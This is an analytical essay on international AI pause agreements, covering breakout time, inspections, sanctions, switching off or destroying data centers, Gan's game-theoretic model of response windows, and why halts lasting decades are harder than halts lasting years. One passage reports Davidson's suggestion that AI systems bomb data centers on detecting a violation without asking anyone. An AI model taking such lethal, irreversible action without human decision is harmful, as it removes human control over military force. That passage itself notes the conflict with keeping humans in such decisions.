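Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. A member of the AI Futures Project made this point to someone who wanted penalties for spreading new methods. The advocate of penalties answered that slowing research is most of the benefit, and that the public already knows enough to want it stopped. How convincing this is depends largely on whether a pause is meant to prevent new models altogether or help people build safer ones.

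Plan A faces the same complaint, since it also bans some research. The critic Séb Krier objected that an elite would decide which research to allow. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the evidence behind each ban would be public. That would help people criticize a bad decision, but not overturn it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the plan has no real procedure for deciding what to ban, only two leaders threatening each other. One Plan A author answered that this would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. MIRI's draft has a clearer procedure, but the same two governments would each have a veto.

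Waiting to prepare policies may not protect free inquiry either. IFP warns that a political backlash against AI could produce broad, poorly reasoned bans, and gives this as one reason to prepare policies now.

Some of Scher's mechanisms are unpleasant even when they work. Inspectors might monitor researchers' computers, make them work in secure rooms without their phones, or give them polygraph tests, which scientists haven't shown to be reliable. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivaled power. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, or that a government would abuse these powers much sooner, has little reason to accept them as the smaller risk.

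Plan A would spare researchers most of this, but the critique objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. It says the plan would cap fully private AI use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for use that leaves records. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan could work with much more private use, and that governments could abuse AI under the alternatives too. MIRI's approach would face a similar problem if inspectors had to read AI agents' work to find illegal research. Scher suggests software that shows people only suspicious material, which would protect privacy as long as nobody changed what the software counted as suspicious.

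## Responding to a violation in time

Limits on compute and research will last only if a government considering cheating expects the others to notice and respond. A breakout is an advance beyond the agreement's limits by a party that abandons the agreement or secretly breaks it. The response window is the time other states have to detect the breakout and act before it gives that party a decisive advantage.

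### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators already use a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to get a forbidden weapon if it stopped complying today. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb by limiting its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. Inspectors only had to notice cheating early enough for other governments to respond.

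A proposal from September 2026, written shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, applies the same idea to AI. Negotiators would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The author counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without humans or help someone carry out a biological attack, and wants this step to take two to three years. A year might be enough for slow governments to react, but the author prefers a longer target because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that aiming for three years might yield only one, and aiming for one might yield only four months.

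A coalition could lengthen breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips. The author thinks AI companies are only one to two years away from fully self-improving AI, so a margin of two to three years would require undoing some existing progress. The author is inclined to delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But downloadable models are only six to eight months behind the leaders, so deleting the best private models could add at most about that much time. The coalition would have to gain the rest by cutting the number of chips.

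Planning a response to a violation is easier for uranium than for AI. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so a state with partly enriched uranium has a head start, but that uranium doesn't make its centrifuges work any faster. A better AI model, however, helps researchers build the next one, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than getting from 60% to 80%. A harmless model may therefore be so close to a dangerous capability that no one could act in time to stop a violator from reaching it.

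### Inspections and sanctions

The mildest response is to ask for an explanation. Under MIRI's draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. If everyone cooperated, the process could probably take less than two weeks.

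States would have little reason not to request an inspection. The problem is that the accused state may refuse. In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency received intelligence about undeclared plutonium in North Korea and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments can infer from a refusal that something is probably wrong, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

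If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures. The United States and China each have a veto, so either would probably have to sanction the other without the council.

Such sanctions would invite retaliation. According to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, China forced Trump to negotiate by withholding rare earths and the magnets made from them, which shut down important production lines in the United States and Europe. Treasury Secretary Bessent promised to reduce American dependence on these Chinese supplies within 18 to 24 months. While that dependence lasts, Beijing can respond to sanctions by imposing economic costs on the United States almost immediately. Sanctions usually take years to change a government's policy, so a government that hopes to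 finish a covert project within months might accept them.

Deciding on a response in advance would at least save time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages its AI, and describes the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. Officials would have a detailed, mostly secret plan, and the public version would be deliberately vaguer. Governments would need a similar plan for treaty violations, because starting to debate their options only after a breakout would use up part of the time they have to respond.

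### Cutting off chips

Refusing to sell new chips is a natural punishment, but the violator keeps the chips it already has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the effect with a model of a country trying to catch up with a rival that has paused. In the model, halving the growth of the country's research capacity lengthens the time it needs from 12 months to 13.3. An embargo against China would do even less if Huawei could replace the missing chips.

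It is also unclear whether Washington would keep an embargo in place. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes one direction for American policy that would freeze China's chip industry at its present level, and another, a "sliding scale", that would allow more sales in the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology. It says the Trump administration lacks a well-coordinated technology policy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, so a Chinese government might reasonably expect an embargo to weaken.

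### Restarting one's own program

A government can respond to a breakout by ending its own pause. This is one of the more believable threats because it doesn't require a vote or an attack. But it also destroys the pause the government was trying to protect. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster may prefer to keep waiting and hope that the other side fails, so the threat is least convincing from the governments that take the danger most seriously.

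### Switching off or destroying data centers

Governments could also build in a way to switch off each other's chips. In Plan A, the chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. A shutdown should be easier to order than an attack, because it would kill nobody and the government could reverse it if it had made a mistake. But it might be too easy to order, because a government could also threaten a shutdown in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. A determined state might also secretly disable the mechanism beforehand, and the security features of current chips are too weak to rule that out.

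The most severe response is to destroy the data centers or sabotage the project inside them. In its draft, MIRI invokes the right of self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and argues that the danger from superintelligence may justify acting first. The draft's measures would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

Even without a treaty, a state might refrain from a breakout because it expected such an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, calls this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime. Secret data centers would undermine it, as would those in bunkers or on submarines, which rivals couldn't easily damage. The agenda suggests that states might agree early not to build them.

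Whether anyone would carry out the threat depends on what governments believe about AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a state will slow down only if it sees a substantial risk that its rivals will cripple its project or go to war. A state is most likely to see that risk if its rivals regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to a decisive advantage. They expect such deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. An attack on American or Chinese soil could also start a nuclear war, so neither government would want to order one based on ambiguous power-meter readings.

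### States outside the coalition

A pause gives countries outside it time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. A longer pause therefore needs nearly every capable country to join, or some way of stopping those that don't.

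MIRI proposes rewards and punishments. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Countries outside the coalition couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and their stock of chips would gradually shrink as the chips wore out. Members would also ban imports of these countries' AI services. Paying former AI developers to do safer work would make them more expensive for an outside country to hire. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

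These threats are more credible than threats between the United States and China. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them, and few could retaliate effectively. An embargo would also seriously harm a country that can't make its own chips.

The nuclear precedents are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. Severe sanctions didn't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Other states have had to sabotage Iran's nuclear program repeatedly, which suggests that each attack only delayed it. Delay might be enough for a pause of a few years. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips.

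The outside country could end the pause even if its project fails. MIRI worries that coalition members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they aren't sure they can stop an outside project.

### Data centers within the rival's reach

Plan A deliberately makes it easy for the United States and China to destroy each other's compute, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could reach them quickly, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces are supposed to move on the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its chips rather than let the United States capture them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Fighting over buildings in a third country might be less likely to lead to nuclear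 war than an attack on either power's own territory.

The scenario depends on this threat because its stock of chips keeps growing while software is held back. Davidson explains the problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the build-up would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also immediately use every algorithm that regulators had published and banned.

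At that speed, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation might be too late. Even if they confirmed it in time, the violator could copy its models and methods to another site before anyone destroyed the data centers, and then lead the race to rebuild. It might also send troops to defend the data centers, so Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own.

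A third AI power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centers within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout, and couldn't prevent one that China and Europe planned together.

Davidson most doubts that a government would go through with the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages each side from attacking. In Plan A, a government enforces the deal by attacking, so the same fear discourages enforcement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

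China would have another reason to hesitate. Plan A lets countries store some chips where rivals can't destroy them, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. In 2040 China has somewhat more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in storage. If China carried out its threat, it would go from being fairly close behind the United States to being very far behind.

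Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers as soon as they detected a violation, without asking anyone. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Letting AI systems make this decision would also contradict the two presidents' reported agreement to keep humans in military decisions.

Destruction on this scale is also useless against small violations, since no government would sacrifice its economy over a mislabeled training run. The AI Futures Project accepts that adding so many chips makes sense only if verification and the threat of destruction are both reliable. Davidson is still sympathetic to the overall plan, and thinks people who expect disaster without it should regard a faster intelligence explosion as a small additional drawback.

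### Gan's model of the response window

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two governments could sustain a pause if either might cheat in secret. In the main example, the leading country is six months ahead. Both halt once AI can automate coding and plan to stay paused for 36 months.

The country behind, which Gan calls the follower, advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap every month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, so the follower slows down. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, although it started only six months behind. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

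*t* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*,

where *G* is the initial gap, *δ* is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

The leader's time to respond is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. This time gets shorter as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is pausing, and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower waits two years before it cheats, it has four times its original research capacity and needs only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would be good enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, when catching up would take only 8.61 months.

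### The condition for cooperation

Gan gives each country a payoff for four outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Payoff in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries pause | *P* | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | *B* | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | *R* | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | *S* | 0.6 |

The payoffs are based on assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 for each country.

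Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring changes this by creating a chance of getting caught. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that gets caught ends up in a race, worth *R*, and one that escapes gets *B*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

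*m* ≥ ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*P* − *R*)] / *w*.

Monitoring also costs money. If each country pays *k* for every unit of *m*, it will agree to pay no more than it gains from a pause, which is *P* − *R*. Both requirements can be met only if

ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*P* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*P* − *R*) / *k*.

For each country, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than the country gains from cooperating. With Gan's *k* of 27, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056 discoveries a month. Deterring cheating takes 0.383/*w* discoveries a month, so the response window *w* has to be at least 6.89 months.

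| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Will both countries pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it holds until month 31.8, when so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't agree at all. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation holds only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

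An agreement can also include terms that help it last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, a pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that this would move the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### Deterrence with a 32% chance of detection

The monitoring that just deters cheating gives inspectors only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. A breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It doesn't pay because the 32% chance of ending up in a race outweighs the gain from succeeding:

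0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5,

which is what the country gets from complying.

This is reassuring if both governments calculate as they do in the model. It is much less so if one of them values victory more, underestimates the risk of a catastrophe or expects not to get caught. At the start of the pause, inspectors would need to make about 0.19 discoveries a month to have a 90% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is more than three times the rate either country is willing to pay for in the example. Even if they spent everything they gained from the pause on monitoring, the chance would be only about 49%. Cheaper monitoring is therefore worth having even when the agreement already satisfies Gan's condition.

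### When would a government restart?

The calculation assumes that a country that discovers cheating will restart development. In the example it does, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. More generally, Gan finds that restarting is worthwhile if the influence it recovers, allowing for the chance of a catastrophe, outweighs the extra development cost and risk to survival.

The result changes when Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario. A race that starts immediately then leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause. The leader would rather keep waiting than enter such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then holds only until month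 10.4.

A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help cooperation. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is 25% instead of 75%, the leader is willing to resume it from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, they pay for it until month 5.3. In this model, governments have to fear a race enough to pay for a pause, but not so much that they would never resume racing.

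### Closer rivals have less time

China has much less compute than the United States, which helps this kind of agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries couldn't reach an agreement at the original cost, though they could at least begin one at half that cost.

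If two countries have equally capable AI, one that cheats moves ahead immediately because it has no gap to close. According to Gan, how long they can cooperate depends on how large a lead would be decisive. They can cooperate until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, but they can't cooperate at all if six months' worth is enough.

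How long cooperation lasts also depends on how power would be divided after a race. If the leader expected 55% of control instead of half, the follower would have less to lose from cheating, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. A policy that lets China catch up may therefore give Beijing more reason to accept a pause but leave both countries less time to enforce it.

### How far to trust the dates

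Gan presents the dates as illustrations. No evidence supports the values of survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI estimates for new AI computing capacity. Slower growth would move the dates later.

The model also leaves out several ways an agreement could go wrong. In the model, every discovery is true and public, so governments never have to respond to a false alarm or an ambiguous satellite picture. The cost of monitoring doesn't include the secrets that inspectors learn. Governments choose only once in each review period, and a country that starts cheating can't stop. Even when the condition holds, racing remains a stable outcome, since neither country wants to be the only one to pause.

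By contrast, Gan's assumption that a temporary lead is decisive makes the model look too pessimistic. In the main example, a leader that did nothing about a breakout and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only being first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. But Gan also assumes that the follower would get a fixed 12 months' warning if the leader cheated. If that warning time shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

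The speed of AI development has little effect on the date. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to progress from automating coding to surpassing top experts, the date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### What halting chip growth would change

Gan's response window shrinks because compute keeps growing. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. A coalition could instead stop adding chips, which the main example doesn't consider.

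If compute stops growing at the start of the pause, Gan's equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. A later freeze would help less, but any freeze before month 18.9 would, for the rest of the pause, keep the catch-up time above the 6.89 months that cooperation needs. Two countries with equal compute and a six-month gap would still need cheaper monitoring. At half the original cost, they could cooperate for about five months if compute kept growing, or throughout the pause if it were frozen.

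The real effect would be smaller, because algorithms improve too. The model leaves out leaked or secretly discovered algorithms that a cheat could save up during the pause. These would keep shrinking the response window even if nobody added a chip. A freeze also does nothing about hidden chips that a country already has.

A freeze would fit MIRI's draft but not Plan A, which relies on growth to keep legal projects ahead of covert ones. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Growth in Plan A slows to between 1.3- and 2-fold a year after 2034, so Gan's clock would run more slowly during the plan's pause from 2035 to 2040 than in the example. But by then the countries would already have enormous numbers of chips.

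Davidson leans toward the opposite approach: states would ban new chip factories and additional compute but let AI improve slowly through better software, which would make a breakout slower. The main drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient models that don't. Better software would also leak to covert projects, although companies could favor methods that work only on very large clusters or particular chips.

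Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for limiting chips first because that decision is easier to reverse. If software turns out to be the greater danger, the coalition can allow more chips later. If it builds the chips first and then finds that it can't detect or stop a breakout quickly enough, it will have to persuade the chips' owners to destroy them.

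## Why decades are harder than years

Gan's main example is a pause of three years. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades if necessary. The argument that decades are much harder than years has four premises:

1. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI.
2. Inspectors' ability to find small hidden sites improves more slowly.
3. A longer pause gives covert projects more time and more chances to succeed.
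4. Governments have to keep supporting the agreement through many changes of leadership.

If algorithms improve faster than detection, each year of a pause is riskier than the one before. Even if every year carried the same risk, thirty years would be riskier than five because there would be more chances to cheat and more changes of government. The point about chances to cheat is mostly arithmetic, but the claims about algorithms and governments are empirical, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from a world without a pause.

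### How slow would research have to become?

Central estimates of recent algorithmic progress range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. These estimates support the premise when research is unrestricted, but nobody has measured progress under a research ban because there has never been one. An easier question is how slow progress would have to be.

Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, and that a hidden site can perform *H* FLOP in a year. For a pause of *t* years to end before the site can train that model within a year, the requirement must fall each year by a factor of less than

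(10^27 / *H*)^(1/*t*).

| Length of pause | Fastest tolerable progress, hidden site of 10,000 H100s | Fastest tolerable progress, hidden site of 100 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 1.5-fold a year | 3.8-fold a year |
| 10 years | 1.2-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year |
| 30 years | 1.07-fold a year | 1.25-fold a year |

A five-year pause would hold despite threefold progress if inspectors could find every cluster larger than 100 H100s, but if a government could hide 10,000 H100s, progress would have to slow drastically. A thirty-year pause would require progress to nearly stop in either case.

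A strict research ban might achieve that. Scher guessed that a ban would leave 1–10% of the present research effort. Under Tadepalli's illustrative formula, with sixfold progress as the starting point, a hidden site of 100 H100s could train the dangerous model after about 13 years if 10% of the effort remained, and after about 47 years if 1% did. Across Scher's range, a pause could therefore fail in its second decade or last more than 40 years.

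### Does detection keep up?

Detection from outside will plausibly lag behind improvements in algorithms, however much governments spend on it, because a sharper satellite camera wouldn't help much in finding a site that needs only ordinary air conditioning.

Detection through people could improve much more. In discussing Plan A, the AI Futures Project mentions lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring as technologies that could leave the world better prepared after a few decades. If inspectors could ask a few hundred officials about covert projects and trust the answers, they could detect small hidden sites almost as easily as large ones. But no reliable lie detector exists, and a halt on AI might delay one.

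A growing stock of chips also makes verification harder. As *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out, inspectors must account for a larger percentage of the total to rule out a covert project of a given size. To rule out 100,000 hidden H100s, they would have to account for 99.5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but 99.9998% of the 60 billion that Plan A expects by 2034.

### Cumulative risk

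If a covert project has a chance *p* of succeeding in any one year, the chance that one succeeds within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. The 2% is an illustrative assumption, but it happens to be close to a guess in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal at around 20%, apparently over the first ten years, or about 2.2% a year.

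The yearly chance would probably change over time. The table compares a constant 2% chance with one that starts at 2% and falls or rises by a tenth of its value every year.

| Yearly chance of a successful covert project | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts at 2% and falls | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Stays at 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| Starts at 2% and rises | 12% | 28% | 97% |

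Whether the risk of a pause failing rises or falls with time hardly matters over five years, but over thirty it determines whether the pause is fairly likely to hold or almost certain to fail.

Better algorithms increase the risk from covert projects, but several things might reduce it. Hidden chips wear out, and if the coalition tracks every new chip, a covert project can't replace them. Fewer engineers each year would have experience of training a large model. A covert project also has to stay secret for as long as it runs. If it had a 10% chance of exposure every year, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years undiscovered. But a government with its own chip factory might find ways to divert new chips, and one that waited for better algorithms could keep its project short.

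### Plan A's ten years

Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, if China hid 1.5% of its compute and used it to build a military AI, it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before the AI could set off an intelligence explosion and give China a decisive advantage. The essay is vaguer on the separate question of how long inspectors can keep track of compute. It suggests that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, and that the world should be finished with the deal "before a few decades are up".

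A deal can last "a few decades" only if algorithms improve slowly. In the table of tolerable progress, with 100 H100s as the academic hardware and 10^27 FLOP as the requirement, algorithms could improve at most about 1.4-fold a year for the deal to last twenty years. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it also publishes most of the research, which makes such a low rate harder to believe.

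The ten-year figure is uncertain too. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the world has very roughly 50 million H100-equivalents today, that would be 250,000, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in under four months. The ten-year estimate presumably reflects the research a covert project would have to do before such a run was useful. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

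### Changes of government

A five-year pause includes one or two American presidential elections, and a thirty-year pause includes seven or eight. If we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance in each presidential term that the United States would abandon the agreement, the chance of it doing so within seven terms is 52%. Xi Jinping is 73, so a thirty-year agreement would almost certainly also have to survive a change of leader in Beijing.

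The AI Futures Project considers political failure a bigger danger than covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. According to the post, that outcome would be slightly less bad than a covert project overtaking the deal, but it is more than twice as likely, which outweighs the difference.

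If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would become 88% over thirty. That may be too pessimistic. One of Plan A's authors has put the risk over the first five years at 35–40%. Combined with the ten-year figure, this implies that a deal that survived its first five years would have only about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. An agreement might well become more stable over time, as officials build careers around it and companies stop planning for its end. These estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has data on this for AI.

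### The case against a permanent halt

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. His main precedents are the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If the world does nothing with a pause for fifty years, he expects the agreement to fall apart and leave everyone back where they started. He therefore wants a plan to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two.

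If a pause collapsed, the world might even be worse off than before it began. The United States would probably have lost its lead, since China and others can catch up while the frontier stands still. The public might also no longer be willing to slow down. Davidson, writing for Forethought, adds that under Plan A more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and methods for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. Plan A would be partly responsible for this, since a MIRI-style halt would leave fewer chips and fewer new methods for a renewed race. The collapse of such a halt might therefore be less sudden.

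Alexander also argues that delay prolongs the world's exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. As alignment research makes AI safer, another year of waiting eventually adds more risk than it removes. Weighing only these risks against the safety gained, he thinks a delay of decades would be justified but one of centuries would not, so his argument counts against a permanent halt but hardly against MIRI's.

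The AI Futures Project would respond to these problems by training stronger AIs under supervision during the deal and using them for alignment research. If the deal collapsed after three years, those AIs would already have done a lot of that research, whereas a complete halt of the same length would have given researchers extra time but no help from stronger AIs. This argument depends on the stronger AIs being both safe and useful, which MIRI doubts.

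### MIRI's case for a long halt

Scher and colleagues think a halt of decades may be necessary, though they don't claim it would be easy. Their reason is that researchers know little about how to align superintelligence and may not solve the problem soon. They also think AI could reach a point of no return before anyone recognizes it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares continued development to driving toward a cliff in fog, when you know you are getting closer to the edge but not where it is.

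Scher and colleagues respond to the four premises by arguing that the parts of the agreement protect each other. Limits on chips make it harder to test new algorithms, and limits on research help the chip limits stay effective for longer. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and Scher and colleagues hope that rules for this group would barely affect other fields.

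The parts of a pause agreement can fail together. If a secret project finds a much more efficient algorithm, the limit on chips becomes less effective. The project also becomes harder to discover, because it needs to buy fewer chips and hire fewer people.

Scher and colleagues think limiting computing power gets harder the longer governments wait, because AI may speed up its own development, more people will own suitable chips, and the supply chain may lose its bottlenecks. A late start therefore makes both the first year and the later decades of a pause harder.

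A ban might also last because people come to see the forbidden work as shameful. No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning, yet there is still no confirmed case of it thirty years after scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Stigma doesn't stop everyone, however. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, against the consensus of his field, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Human cloning offers no military advantage and little profit. Governments and companies would have much stronger reasons to want superintelligence, so stigma alone would probably not hold them back for long.

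Some people want a long slowdown without a complete halt. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms keep improving, more slowly than they do now, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For a hidden site of 100 H100s to remain harmless for 15 years, algorithmic progress would have to slow to 1.6-fold a year; for 30 years, it would have to slow to 1.25-fold. Limits on chips might not slow it that much, because Barnett found that many past innovations had needed very little compute.

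### How long have arms control treaties lasted?

| Treaty | In force | Main failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty, on missile defenses | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| START I and New START | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
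| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | North Korea built a bomb; Iraq, Libya and others ran secret programs |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret program |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining |

The three agreements between Washington and Moscow each lasted about thirty years. Three endings in about 91 combined years is a rate of 3.3% a year. At this rate, a treaty would have a 28% chance of ending within ten years and a 63% chance within thirty. The sample is crude. It includes only treaties that lasted long enough to become famous, and it leaves out the Iran deal. It still suggests that the estimate of 50% in ten years is somewhat pessimistic, although that estimate includes serious degradation as well as collapse.

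The START agreements also show that treaties can survive political upheaval, despite how they ended. The Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 and dissolved that December, but Russia took over its obligations. The agreements then survived several changes of American president. But inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so New START went without one of its main methods of verification for its last six years. Losing inspections for six years would do much more damage to an AI pause, because algorithms would keep improving, while nuclear warheads change slowly.

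The three treaties open to all countries have lasted better, at least on paper. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to last 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since American security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

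North Korea is the one country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and went on to build a bomb. It joined in 1985, announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. One such case in 56 years is a rate of about 1.8% a year, very close to the 2% in the example above, though a single case can't establish a rate. More importantly, a single failure could be far worse under an AI treaty. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but Scher and colleagues believe that one successful superintelligence project could kill everyone. If they are right, an AI treaty with the same record would be a disaster.

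The nuclear regime has also had to cope with changing technology. The first enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. A modern centrifuge plant is far smaller and uses much less power, and Iran put one inside a mountain. These changes made enrichment harder to detect, but they took decades. The computing power needed for a given AI capability could fall further in a few years than the size and electricity use of enrichment plants did in half a century.

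The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent for a deal led by two great powers. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued for nearly two decades. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. The program's size and duration weaken the hope that a large covert project would soon produce a whistleblower. But the convention had no inspectors, and American intelligence suspected the truth early on, so a treaty with serious verification should do better.

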